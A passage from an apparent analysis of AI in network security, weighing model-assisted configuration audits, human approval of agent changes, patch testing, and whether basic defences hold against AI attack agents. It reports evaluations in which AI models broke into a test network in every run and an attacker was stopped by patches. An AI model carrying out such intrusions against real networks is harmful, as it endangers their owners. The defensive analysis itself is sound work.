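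An ordinary program can already search thousands of configuration files for default passwords or old versions of SNMP, consistently and with little computing power. A model should be more useful for finding problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a temporary exception still in place after six years, or two settings that are harmless separately but together open a path from the internet. The files also contain passwords and show how the network is laid out, so sending them to an outside AI company creates another place where someone could steal them.

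Letting a model make changes is riskier than letting it look for problems, since an agent can lock itself out, as two of the defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* did. It makes sense to let the model propose changes and have an engineer approve them, though the company can then make only as many fixes in a day as the engineer can approve.

AI can help manufacturers write patches sooner, but owners generally can't write their own for a router because they don't have its source code. More patches also mean more work for the people who install them, who were already falling behind in 2025. Owners would probably gain more from AI that tests and installs patches than from AI that finds more flaws. A model could build a copy of the network, apply the update to it, and compare how traffic flows before and after. The copy would have to include the odd, undocumented connections that updates tend to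 break.

### Whether basic measures are still enough

Most official advice assumes that established defences are still effective against AI agents. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* draws five urgent steps from the NCSC's publications: expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with old technology, strengthen logins and prepare for incidents. The same advice would have applied in 2016, and attacks so far mostly support it. Patches and closed ports stopped the FortiGate attacker, and a rule against unapproved changes kept the attacker in Unit 42's ransom case from planting backdoors.

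The main evidence against this view is Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run against a network that already had most of the internal protections that official advice recommends.

The FortiGate attacker and the Astra models probably got different results largely because the Astra models were better, though Zero Energy's missing patches and lack of a security team may also have contributed. Their starting points don't explain the difference, since both were already inside a network when they met these defences. The FortiGate attacker also had less reason to persist because easier victims were available, while the Astra models had only one network to attack. The FortiGate victims were therefore protected partly because other networks were weaker, and this protection shrinks if an attacker can afford to spend $168 on a determined attempt against each network.

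Because the models effectively started inside the network, Zero Energy doesn't show that they could get past an up-to-date firewall that has no exposed management page and requires a second factor for VPN access. Until someone tests that, there is a stronger case for closing exposed interfaces than for relying on hardened machines behind them.

Closing an interface works only if the device blocks the traffic its owner thinks it blocks, and even Zero Energy's designers were wrong about what their router blocked. An owner should try to reach the management page from an outside connection after every change, since the settings alone may not show what the device actually blocks.
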